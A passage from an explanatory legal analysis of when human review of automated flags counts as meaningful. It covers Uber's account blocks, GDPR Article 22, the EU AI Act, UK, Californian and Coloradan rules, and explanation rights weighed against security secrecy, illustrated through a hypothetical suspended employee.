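News reports differ slightly on whether Uber denies ever having automated permanent blocks. Reuters reports that Uber flatly denied it. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports that Uber said it *no longer* closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would suggest that it once did. The Reuters version is probably safer to rely on, because DutchNews took at least part of Uber's response from Reuters.

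Uber has appealed. As of the Board's summary in October 2026, no court had given a final ruling, so the authority's findings may still change. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, said in August that it was preparing a class action for compensation.

### When a temporary block costs a driver money

The authority treated a temporary block as a decision with significant effects because a blocked driver can't take rides or earn money. If the appeal upholds that view, a measure won't fall outside Article 22 just because it is called temporary. The view is also right about the effect on drivers. Suppose someone earns €150 a day through the app and Uber blocks them for four days before finding that they did nothing wrong. Restoring the account doesn't replace the €600 they lost.

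This makes the platform case harder than Ines's. Her firm can block one archive overnight while she keeps her salary and most of her work, so the containment measure does her little harm. A driver can't work without the login, so a platform that freezes it is making a decision about the driver's livelihood, even if it only means to allow time for an investigation.

Uber could often protect itself with a narrower measure than a block. If it suspects a detour, it could withhold the disputed part of the fare and let the driver keep working. A shared account is more serious because a stranger may be driving the passengers, so an immediate block may be justified. A person should then review the block within hours, and Uber should pay the driver for the lost time if the suspicion was wrong. None of the rulings required that payment for temporary blocks, but without it, lifting a mistaken block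 doesn't restore the income the driver lost.

The 2023 ruling also shows fairly concretely what records reviewers should keep. For each driver, Uber needed a record of the decision, what the driver had said, and why that did or didn't change the two employees' minds. It also needed overall figures on how often the team had cleared drivers the software had flagged. The court wanted evidence of what employees had done, which a protocol describing what they should do could not provide.

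## When does the law treat a human's involvement as real?

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to determine whether Uber's employees had made decisions or only approved what the software proposed. Other laws depend on the same distinction, but they define a real human decision differently. Under some, the rules on automated decisions no longer apply once a person has genuinely decided. Others impose a duty to provide a capable person, whoever makes the decision.

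In the "approve" button version of his job, Peter confirms what the tool proposes without looking into it. His involvement fails most of the legal tests, though on different grounds, and some laws may not cover his employer's tool at all.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a contract with the person requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

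In joint guidelines in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let any company avoid the rule by having an employee click to approve each decision. They said an employee who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Peter has the authority, but his involvement doesn't count because nothing he does affects what happens to Ines.

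In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

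The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have had to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Companies buy security flags in much the same way. Suppose an identity-checking firm tells a delivery platform that certain couriers' documents are probably forged, and the platform blocks 98 of every 100. The firm may then have made an automated decision about each courier, even though a platform employee pressed the button. It is less clear that the ruling helps Ines, because her employer runs the tool itself, so no score passes to another company. She would probably do better to argue that Peter's approval was a formality.

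A court needs some idea of how accurate a system's flags are before it can use a reviewer's agreement rate as evidence. If 95% of the flags were right, a careful reviewer would confirm about 95% of them, so a high agreement rate wouldn't prove that the reviewer was a rubber stamp. At Ines's firm only about 8% are right, so a reviewer who confirmed nearly all of them would almost certainly not be checking.

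In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a way to cut companies' compliance costs. The proposal would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A platform could then argue more easily that it needs automatic suspensions to run its service, and it would matter less often whether a human had really decided.

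The proposal is not yet law. The EU member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Earlier that month, the camps in Parliament were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). In November, Turki reported on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights (*Digitaler Omnibus*, 2026).

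### The AI Act's duty to equip the overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk systems, including those meant for decisions about dismissing workers and those meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Ines's insider-risk tool probably falls under Annex III, although its provider might argue that the tool protects data and doesn't evaluate anyone.

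Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. The provider must enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

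An employer breaks these rules if the person rubber-stamping the system's proposals lacks training, power or support. Peter is trained and can reject a proposal, so the best argument against his employer is probably that he lacks support, because he has to handle 200 alarms in a shift and fill in a form for every rejection. Article 14 is easier to satisfy. A provider could put a warning about automation bias on Peter's screen and give him a working "reject" button, and he could still approve everything. The Act mostly covers what overseers are able to do, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what they did in a particular case. Complying with the Act therefore doesn't guarantee compliance with Article 22.

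The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which is recognising people at a distance by comparing biometric data, such as their faces, with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to police, border, migration and asylum work where two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

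A shop that matched faces on camera against a list of suspected thieves would need the two checks, if the practice were lawful at all. But the rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so it would not have required two reviewers for the selfie check that led to the courier Pa Edrissa Manjang losing his Uber Eats account. Requiring two people to check "separately" is better than Uber's requirement that two employees agree, though both people could still start from the same poor photograph.

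Providers can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk only on the grounds that it does a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The Act rules out this argument for any system that profiles people, so the provider of a tool that scores workers' behaviour can't say that it merely prepares a human's decision. Providers who make the argument must document their assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps that duty but simplifies how they register such systems.

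The same regulation postponed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union said it did so because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national enforcement bodies. A system already on the market or in service by the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

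Ines's employer could thus install its tool in November 2027 and use it without these duties for as long as the design stayed much the same. Security software changes constantly, so there may be disputes about which updates are significant. The 2026 regulation also relaxed companies' general duty to ensure that employees understand AI sufficiently. Companies now only have to take measures that support employees' learning. The duty to assign trained overseers to high-risk systems is separate.

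### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU law leaves the definition to guidelines and courts. Under the Act, anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. An insider-risk score is a profile of someone's behaviour, so the more Peter relies on it, the weaker his employer's case that his involvement was meaningful. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

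The Act doesn't specify what the human must do. Under the data protection regulator's guidance on AI, written before the Act, reviewers must play an active part and not apply recommendations routinely. They must weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, take other factors into account, and have the authority and competence to go against it. In the "approve" button version, Peter would fail nearly all of these requirements. In the one-hour veto version, the suspension takes effect automatically if he does nothing, so his employer would struggle to show that he took part in it.

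Failing the test has become less serious for British employers, however. Since February 2026, they may generally automate significant decisions if they inform the person and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. A platform that automatically blocked couriers over a face mismatch would therefore face tighter rules than an employer that automatically suspended Ines over a download count.

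### California and Colorado

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology will apply from 1 January 2027. Under their definition of human involvement, as described in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a person must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside the other relevant facts, and have the power to make or change the decision on that basis.

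All three parts must be present. Peter meets the first and third, since he knows the tool and can reject a proposal, but not the second, because he doesn't analyse anything. His employer would therefore owe Ines notice that it used the tool, access to information about how it did so, and either a way to opt out or a human appeal. If Peter had also met the second part, the tool would not have counted as automated decision-making technology for this decision, and Ines would have had none of those rights under the regulations. The regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, which a firm of 10,000 people would almost certainly exceed.

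Colorado's legislature passed an AI act in 2024, then repealed and re-enacted it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new version also starts on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules before then, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

Human involvement matters at two points in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The law applies only if a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If the decision goes against someone, they can then ask for "meaningful human review", as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained and able to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and know the output's main factors and limitations.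 They must also not "default to the system output", wording that comes closer than anything in the other laws to describing what is wrong with rubber-stamping.

It can be hard to prove that an AI system's output influenced a decision-maker. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards in August. Both presume influence if the output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision matched it. They differ in what counts as a trivial factor and in how a company can rebut the presumption.

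Under the first standard, the output is trivial only if its effect on the outcome was negligible. A company could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer recorded a judgement before seeing the output. Under the second, the output may count as trivial if independent information played a significantly larger role. The company would show that a knowledgeable reviewer with authority had independently examined substantial other information, and that this information supported the decision.

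According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the department's interim draft of 6 October adopted the second standard and kept the presumption. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw argues that it penalises accuracy and discourages human review, because a good reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger it.

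Crenshaw is right that one matching decision is weak evidence of whether the reviewer thought independently. But the presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence, and a company whose reviewer did the work should have it, whereas Ines has no access to Peter's notes. A company that loses the argument owes the person notice, a description of the system's role and a chance of review, which is a modest burden if the decision was sound. Losing doesn't make the decision unlawful.

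The second standard faces a stronger objection from the other side. The investigator version of Peter rings the manager and talks to Ines, so his employer could probably show that the score was a minor factor in his final decision. Yet he would never have looked at Ines without the flag. Under the first standard she would have a better chance of keeping her rights, because the flag started the investigation, which is hardly a trifling role. EPIC, a US privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules in October.

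The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) describes the review in unusual detail. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. Management may not steer reviewers and must shield them from retaliation. No automated decision-making technology may assist them. They have 45 days, and where possible the company must suspend the adverse outcome while they work. The company must keep a record of who reviewed the case, when, what evidence they had and the reasons for their decision.

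In one example in that draft, the reviewer has to do much less. A shop refuses someone a credit card because of a low credit score, and the reviewer only confirms that the system worked as intended, without examining the underlying evidence. That kind of review would not help Ines, because the tool worked as intended when it counted 4,000 files. In another example, the system lacked important information, and the reviewer has to consider new evidence from the person. Ines would need this second kind of review, so she should mention the phone call in her request.

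Ines may not get that far, because Colorado's law excludes activities relating to fraud prevention, including identity verification, or to technologies used for cybersecurity. An employer could argue that an insider-risk tool is a cybersecurity technology and that a suspension based on its flag is an activity relating to it. Ines could answer that suspending her is a personnel decision, whatever software prompted it. If the employer is right, the law's definition of human review won't apply to many of the decisions security teams make.

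Platform drivers face a further obstacle in Colorado, because the law's employment category covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. California's regulations also cover independent contractors. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's law, and Crenshaw reports that the department plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

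### "A principal basis" in US federal agencies

For federal agencies, the main document is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines high-impact AI as a system whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety (quoted in Froude, 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*). Agencies must assess the impact of such systems, train their users and let affected people appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

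The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided that several of its tools were not high-impact, even though the memorandum presumes that such tools are. According to Froude, it reasoned that staff didn't fully rely on the output when they decided or acted. One of the tools is a surveillance tower that monitors the border, works out whether something in view is likely to be a person and alerts border agents. The department explained that the tower's software "merely alerts to the presence of an item" of a kind it has learned to recognise.

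Froude, who works for Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that often sues the Trump administration, makes two arguments against this. The first is that people can't disregard an output once they have seen it, so it becomes part of the basis for whatever they do next. The second is that agents can't watch the whole border, so the tower determines what they look at and where armed officers go.

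The psychological argument is too broad. If every output someone had read counted as a principal basis for what they did next, the word "principal" would exclude almost nothing. How strongly people follow a machine's output also depends on the task and on what else they know.

The argument about selection is stronger, though it applies to some decisions more than others. An agent who drives to the spot can see whether the tower detected a person or a cow, so DHS has a reasonable case that the alert is not a principal basis for an arrest. But the alert is often the only basis for sending agents there. DHS also seems to have applied the wrong standard. An output can be *a* principal basis for a decision without being the only one, so showing that staff didn't "fully" rely on it doesn't rule that out.

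An agency could defend a personnel alert in the same way, by saying that the software only alerts and staff decide. But an alert can affect someone's work before staff decide anything, as the contractor MANTECH's complaint about unresolved vetting alerts shows. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, so it may not govern the vetting of people with security clearances.

A reviewer who rubber-stamps an AI's output should easily fail the federal test, since the output is the only basis for the decision. But the agency classifies its own tools, and it can do so by describing how staff are supposed to use them. The Amsterdam court didn't let Uber rely on such a description.

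### Where the tests differ

| Test | What a rubber stamp fails on | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | He has no real influence on the result | The decision counts as solely automated and needs a legal exception |
| SCHUFA ruling | His company draws strongly on another firm's score | The firm that produced the score made an automated decision |
| EU AI Act | He lacks competence, training, authority or support | The deployer breaches its duty, from December 2027 at the earliest |
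| UK | His involvement isn't meaningful | The person can have a human intervene and can contest the decision |
| California | He doesn't analyse the output and other information | The person gets notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal |
| Colorado | He defaults to the output or ignores primary evidence | His review doesn't satisfy the person's right to one |
| M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for his decision | The agency must apply safeguards, unless it waives them |

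Most of these tests require authority, which is the easiest condition for a company to document. They barely address time, and none of the laws sets a minimum for each case, so Ines would have to argue that under two and a half minutes is too short for analysis, meaningful involvement or proper support. Only Colorado's draft rules explicitly protect reviewers who disagree with the system. A company could therefore satisfy much of the wording while making it slow and unpleasant for Peter to say no.

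In California and under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company that can show real human involvement escapes the rules on automated decisions. This encourages some companies to employ proper investigators and others to stage an investigation. A person who has just lost their work can't easily tell which the company did, and the rights that would help them find out may apply only if the human involvement wasn't real. The AI Act avoids this problem for tools that profile workers, because its duties apply however much the human contributes. Legislators could do the same for individual rights by tying them to the harm a decision does and to the use of a flag anywhere in the process.

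## What must be explained, and what may be withheld for security?

Someone who loses work over a flag may want two things explained. An *explanation of the output* is an account of why the software produced the flag, such as that Ines downloaded far more files than usual. The *reasons for the decision* are the facts and rules a person uses to justify what they did about the flag. Peter's reasons might be that nobody could confirm Ines had permission, and that the files were sensitive enough to suspend her until somebody could. A firm can give one without the other, as Uber did when it sent two drivers more information about its reviewers but left out the software's logic.

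### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation has made a solely automated decision, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the regulation mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" only in Recital 71. Recitals are introductory text and aren't binding by themselves, so scholars disputed whether the right existed.

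The Court of Justice of the European Union largely ended the dispute with its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment rated CK's finances as too weak. The agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, said that trade secrecy prevented it from explaining further. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce that ruling, but the city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although it had provided nothing new since losing.

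The Vienna court suspected that the agency's information was also false. The agency had sent CK a score indicating very good credit, while the real assessment had apparently found that CK couldn't be trusted with €10 a month. An expert advised the court that CK needed the formula, the data that went into it, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to supply other people's scores from a twelve-month period.

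The EU judges required less than the expert's list but much more than the agency had offered. The agency had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK could understand which personal data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The agency might, for example, tell someone that they would have passed if they had moved house less often.

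The words "actually applied" exclude an account that sounds plausible but doesn't match what the software did. If the agency had used one assessment for the phone company and sent CK another, it had to explain the difference. The judges required this because people who don't understand the reasons for an automated decision can't effectively give their side or contest it. An explanation for Ines should therefore help her find a mistake, if there is one.

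A company also can't decide for itself that its trade secrets outweigh this right. If it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. Two years earlier, the Amsterdam court had dismissed Uber's trade-secret defence partly because Uber hadn't argued it properly, but since C-203/22 even a well-argued claim must go to the authority or a court.

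Enforcing the right can take years. CK won in 2019 and was still trying to get an explanation in 2025. Someone who wanted a phone contract can sign up with another company in the meantime, but a suspended worker may run out of savings.

The ruling also concerns solely automated decisions, so it might not help Ines if Peter had really investigated. She could still request the download log and her risk score, even if her employer didn't have to explain how the tool calculated the score. The judges pointed out that the right to check one's data for errors comes from Article 15's general right of access and also covers a profile an organisation has generated.

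### Article 86 and decisions made by people

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions made by people as well as automated ones. It applies when a deployer decides "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Ines's employer would have to tell her, for example, that its tool flagged the download, that Peter then searched for a written request and found none, and that company policy requires one.

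Human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category either. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, only the system's intended purpose matters. The draft also treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs influence a decision about an individual. If the AI agent that sorts alerts had marked Ines's alert as urgent, or the assistant's summary had left out that the archive was about to move, an explanation that mentioned only the score would be incomplete.

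The employer owes this explanation, although the provider knows more about the tool. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers supply standard descriptions of how to read their systems' explanations, which deployers could use to write their own. An employer would benefit from asking for a similar description before buying the tool, because Peter can't pass on information he doesn't have.

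artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the exceptions. The right doesn't cover systems listed for critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can restrict it further. It also applies only as far as EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes priority where the two overlap. Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation. It also gives people a right to obtain one, which suggests that they have to ask. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) urges the EU to write guidelines telling deployers to provide explanations proactively. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, is concerned with consumers, but a suspended worker has the same problem if she doesn't know that an AI system was involved.

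It is unsettled whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026 after that summer's amendment, which postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August. But Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in Section 1 and is therefore postponed.

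The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national governments from December 2025, says that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect while Article 6 was postponed, because no system would yet count as high-risk. This reasoning concerned the Commission's original proposal, which had a more flexible timetable, but it also fits the final law, which postpones Article 6 as well.

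The Commission's reading is the better one, although it doesn't bind the courts. Article 86 applies only to *high-risk* systems listed in Annex III, and only Article 6 gives that term legal effect for these systems. Ines could argue the opposite. Annex III already lists the systems, and legislators who wanted to delay the right to an explanation could have added Article 86 to the postponed parts. The European Union also justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and an employer can tell someone what its software did without either.

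A worker whose employer uses an older tool may have to wait even longer. The exemption for systems already in use when the postponed rules begin refers to the whole regulation, not just its technical requirements, so its wording seems to include Article 86. Unless someone significantly changes the tool's design, Ines might never have a right to an explanation under the Act.

### Reasons for platform workers

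The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, has stricter rules for people who work through apps, including the self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must have enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to override its systems, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. The platform must also name a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons with them. If it restricts, suspends or closes an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. A worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it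 or, if that's no longer possible, offer adequate compensation.

Under these rules, the software could not have imposed Uber's temporary fraud blocks by itself, however short they were. This restriction protects drivers from losing several days' income to a false flag, but it makes emergencies harder to handle. If a stranger seems to be driving on someone else's account at three in the morning, the platform needs a person on duty to examine the evidence and block the account. It could have the software ask the driver for a new selfie first, but if the driver failed the check because of poor lighting, the software would in effect be blocking the driver again.

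EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a country does so, people there generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. Couriers in a country that missed the deadline therefore still depend mainly on the GDPR and existing national law.

### Six kinds of explanation

In 2020, the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, published guidance that distinguishes six kinds of explanation. The guidance is useful for working out what an employer can disclose, though it isn't law.

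| Kind | What it covers | What Ines might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system and the people reached this result | She downloaded far more than usual, and nobody found a written request |
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for the system and who can review the decision | Peter suspended her, and a named manager can reverse it |
| Data | Which data the organisation used, and how | The tool used file logs but no record of phone calls |
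| Fairness | What the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably | Whether the tool flags people more often for working at night |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | About 8% of the tool's flags are right |
| Impact | How the organisation considered the decision's effects on people | Whether the suspension affects her pay or her record |

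Only the rationale and the data are likely to reveal much about how to avoid the tool, so an employer that cites security can still disclose the other four. A thief would learn almost nothing from the performance figure, but it would be particularly useful to Ines, because an appeal panel that knows most flags are wrong will be less likely to assume that hers is right.

### The case for keeping quiet

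Security teams have several good reasons to withhold information, and each justifies withholding something different.

An explanation can show people how to evade the tool. If Ines's employer told her that it flags anyone who downloads more than ten times their normal volume, a thief could take nine times the normal volume every night for a week without being flagged. In CK's case, the EU judges suggested explaining how far different data would have changed the result, but that is also the most useful kind of explanation for someone who wants to stay below the threshold. A vaguer version does less harm. The employer could tell Ines that the tool wouldn't have flagged a download of her usual size, so that she knows what she has to answer but the threshold stays secret.

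Workers can also learn more by combining facts from several cases than from one letter alone. Suppose the firm states the number of files in each of the roughly 109 letters it sends in a year, and the workers compare them. If the smallest number is 2,600, they know that a download of that size can raise a flag, though not how much lower the threshold is or what else contributed to the score. This is a reason to give round figures, but only a weak reason to leave out the download altogether, since Ines already knows how many files she took.

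An explanation can also expose a source. If a colleague reported that Ines had talked about joining a competitor, she might identify the colleague even from a summary that left out the name. The firm may then have to withhold what the colleague reported, and it should base the suspension on evidence it can disclose.

During an investigation, a warning may also give a thief time to delete files or agree on a story with someone else. This risk justifies silence while the firm secures the evidence, but the justification mostly ends once the firm suspends the person, because the suspension is itself a warning.

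Companies can easily exaggerate how secret their methods are. A thief can already read on Microsoft's website that the amount of activity affects the score in its insider-risk tool, so an employer using the tool reveals very little by telling Ines that the size of her download was unusual.

### Passenger data and software that rewrites its own criteria

Security agencies have stronger reasons for secrecy than most employers, so the limits courts have set for them are informative. Airlines send EU governments their passengers' booking data, and software compares it with watchlists and criteria meant to indicate terrorism or serious crime. The Court of Justice ruled on this practice in June 2022, in case C-817/19, brought by a Belgian human rights association.

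The EU's passenger-data directive requires *pre-determined* criteria. The judges held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention and review. They added that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can tell why they matched a particular passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

A person must also review each match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit that handles the data passes the passenger's name to another authority. This requirement was justified because, according to the judgment, at least five out of six people the automated comparison picked out in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be wrong matches.

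It is less clear whether the ruling allows a model that learned from data once and then stays fixed. Its criteria no longer change, so it could count as pre-determined. But a fixed model can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning, in which case the judges' concern about remedies would still apply. The ruling only interprets the passenger-data directive, so it doesn't ban self-learning tools in the workplace. But Ines's employer would have trouble explaining in June a flag from March if the tool had since updated its baseline for normal behaviour and nobody had saved the earlier version.

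The court also held that, before any lawsuit, the authorities don't necessarily have to reveal the criteria, but passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work well enough to decide whether to sue. If they do sue, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless there is a threat to state security.

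An employer could copy this arrangement. Ines would get the facts about her download and a general description of the tool, while an appeal panel bound to confidentiality would see the threshold. The panel could then discover problems that Ines could not have found by herself, for instance that someone had set the threshold so low that half the department exceeded it during the archive move.

### The essence of the grounds

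A government may want to withhold the facts as well as the method. The Court of Justice dealt with this in 2013 in case C-300/11. A man known as ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived in Britain for about fifteen years with his British wife. When he travelled to Algeria in 2005, the British government barred him from returning on grounds of national security. A special tribunal heard much of the evidence in his absence. Government-approved lawyers represented his interests there, but once they had seen the secret material they could not freely discuss it with him.

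The judges held that ZZ must in any event learn "the essence of the grounds" for the decision. The government could withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger someone or reveal investigative methods, but it had to prove to an independent court that disclosure would really harm state security. The court would also have to consider how much weight to give evidence that he had no chance to answer.

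The ruling thus treats the accusation differently from the proof. If a government says only that someone is a danger to national security, the person can do little but deny it. If it adds that the person met a particular group in a particular city in 1995, the person may be able to show that they were elsewhere. The government doesn't have to say who witnessed the meeting.

"Essence" is a vague word, and a cautious official will read it narrowly. The ruling is also hard on a government whose whole case comes from one informant, because even a short summary might identify that person, and the government may then have to choose between protecting its source and keeping its decision. ZZ's case concerned the right to a fair hearing against a state, so it doesn't directly bind private employers. Still, a firm's position looks weak if it won't tell Ines even what she is accused of, because it is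 claiming more secrecy about a file download than a government may claim about suspected terrorism.

Agence Europe's *Processing of personal data, EU Court of Justice clarifies rules* reports on a later Belgian case, C-333/22, in which the national security authority refused a man a clearance he needed for his job because he had taken part in demonstrations. He wanted to see the police data about him, but under Belgian law he couldn't request it directly, and a supervisory authority had to check it on his behalf. In November 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the outcome of such a check is a legally binding decision, so he can challenge it in court.

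Having an authority check secret data on a person's behalf is a reasonable compromise if disclosure would be dangerous. But the authority can only compare the data with what it knows. It might confirm that the police correctly recorded a man's presence at a demonstration without knowing that he was delivering sound equipment, so someone has to ask him why he was there.

### Clearances in the United States

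Most private employers in the United States can dismiss someone without giving a reason, but people who need access to classified information have more formal rights. A 1995 executive order requires an agency that denies or revokes a clearance to explain why in writing, in as much detail as national security permits. The person can ask for the documents behind the decision, hire a lawyer, reply in writing, appear in person and appeal to a high-level panel. The head of the agency can withhold any of these steps by personally certifying that the step would reveal classified information and damage national security. The order allows no challenge to that certification.

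The courts offer little help if the reasons are bad. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had refused a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear submarines, and then removed him from his job. It had told him that it refused the clearance because he had criminal convictions, had left some of them off a form, and had had problems with alcohol. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the board that hears federal employees' appeals may not review whether the refusal was justified. The board may check only whether the agency actually denied the clearance, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether it could have transferred the employee to a job that didn't require a clearance.

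The majority argued that predicting who might betray secrets requires expert judgement, which outsiders can't easily second-guess. It also held that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". This is a defensible way to protect nuclear submarines, but it means that an innocent person can be denied clearance because the government is uncertain about them. *Egan* leaves some room for claims that an agency violated the Constitution, for example by discriminating by religion, although American courts disagree about how much.

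In Bovens's terms, the agency has to explain itself, but the outside forum can't judge the explanation. Nearly all the accountability therefore has to come from the agency's own appeal panel. This is more worrying when an AI flag is involved, because the board won't ask how often such flags are right, and in most cases neither will a court.

These rights also apply only after a denial or revocation. The employees in MANTECH's complaint about unresolved vetting alerts had no written reasons to dispute and nothing to appeal. Agencies could fix this by treating an alert left open longer than a fixed period, such as 30 days, as a decision that requires reasons.

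### Students who weren't told why

In spring 2025, the US government terminated thousands of international students' records in SEVIS, the database that tracks their status. A student whose record is terminated loses permission to work, so some had to stop teaching, leave research posts or give up their first jobs after graduating.

A Homeland Security official later testified that the department had run the names of about 1.3 million students through an FBI database and got around 6,400 matches. As far as is known, this was an ordinary search of criminal records that didn't use an AI model. A match doesn't mean that someone committed a crime, because the database also holds arrests and charges that didn't lead to a conviction. Some of the matched students had only traffic tickets or dismissed charges.

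Many students learned of the change from their university, which had noticed it in the database. According to the standard entry, a criminal records check had identified the student "and/or" their visa had been revoked. A student couldn't tell which of the two had happened, let alone which incident the government meant. Someone whose charge a court had dismissed in 2019 could have answered by pointing to the dismissal, but nobody had told them that the charge was the problem.

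Students sued across the country, and many judges ordered the government to restore their records at least temporarily. On 25 April the government announced that it would restore them while it wrote a new policy. The lawsuits worked, but by then students had missed weeks of work and paid lawyers to find out what the government could have told them in one sentence.

Secrecy doesn't explain the omission very well. An arrest record isn't an intelligence source, and the student already knew about the arrest. "We acted because of your arrest in Utah on 4 May 2021" would have revealed no detection method that the phrase "criminal records check" hadn't already revealed. An official would also have had to open the file to write it, and some officials would then have noticed that the charge no longer existed.

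### Two letters to Ines

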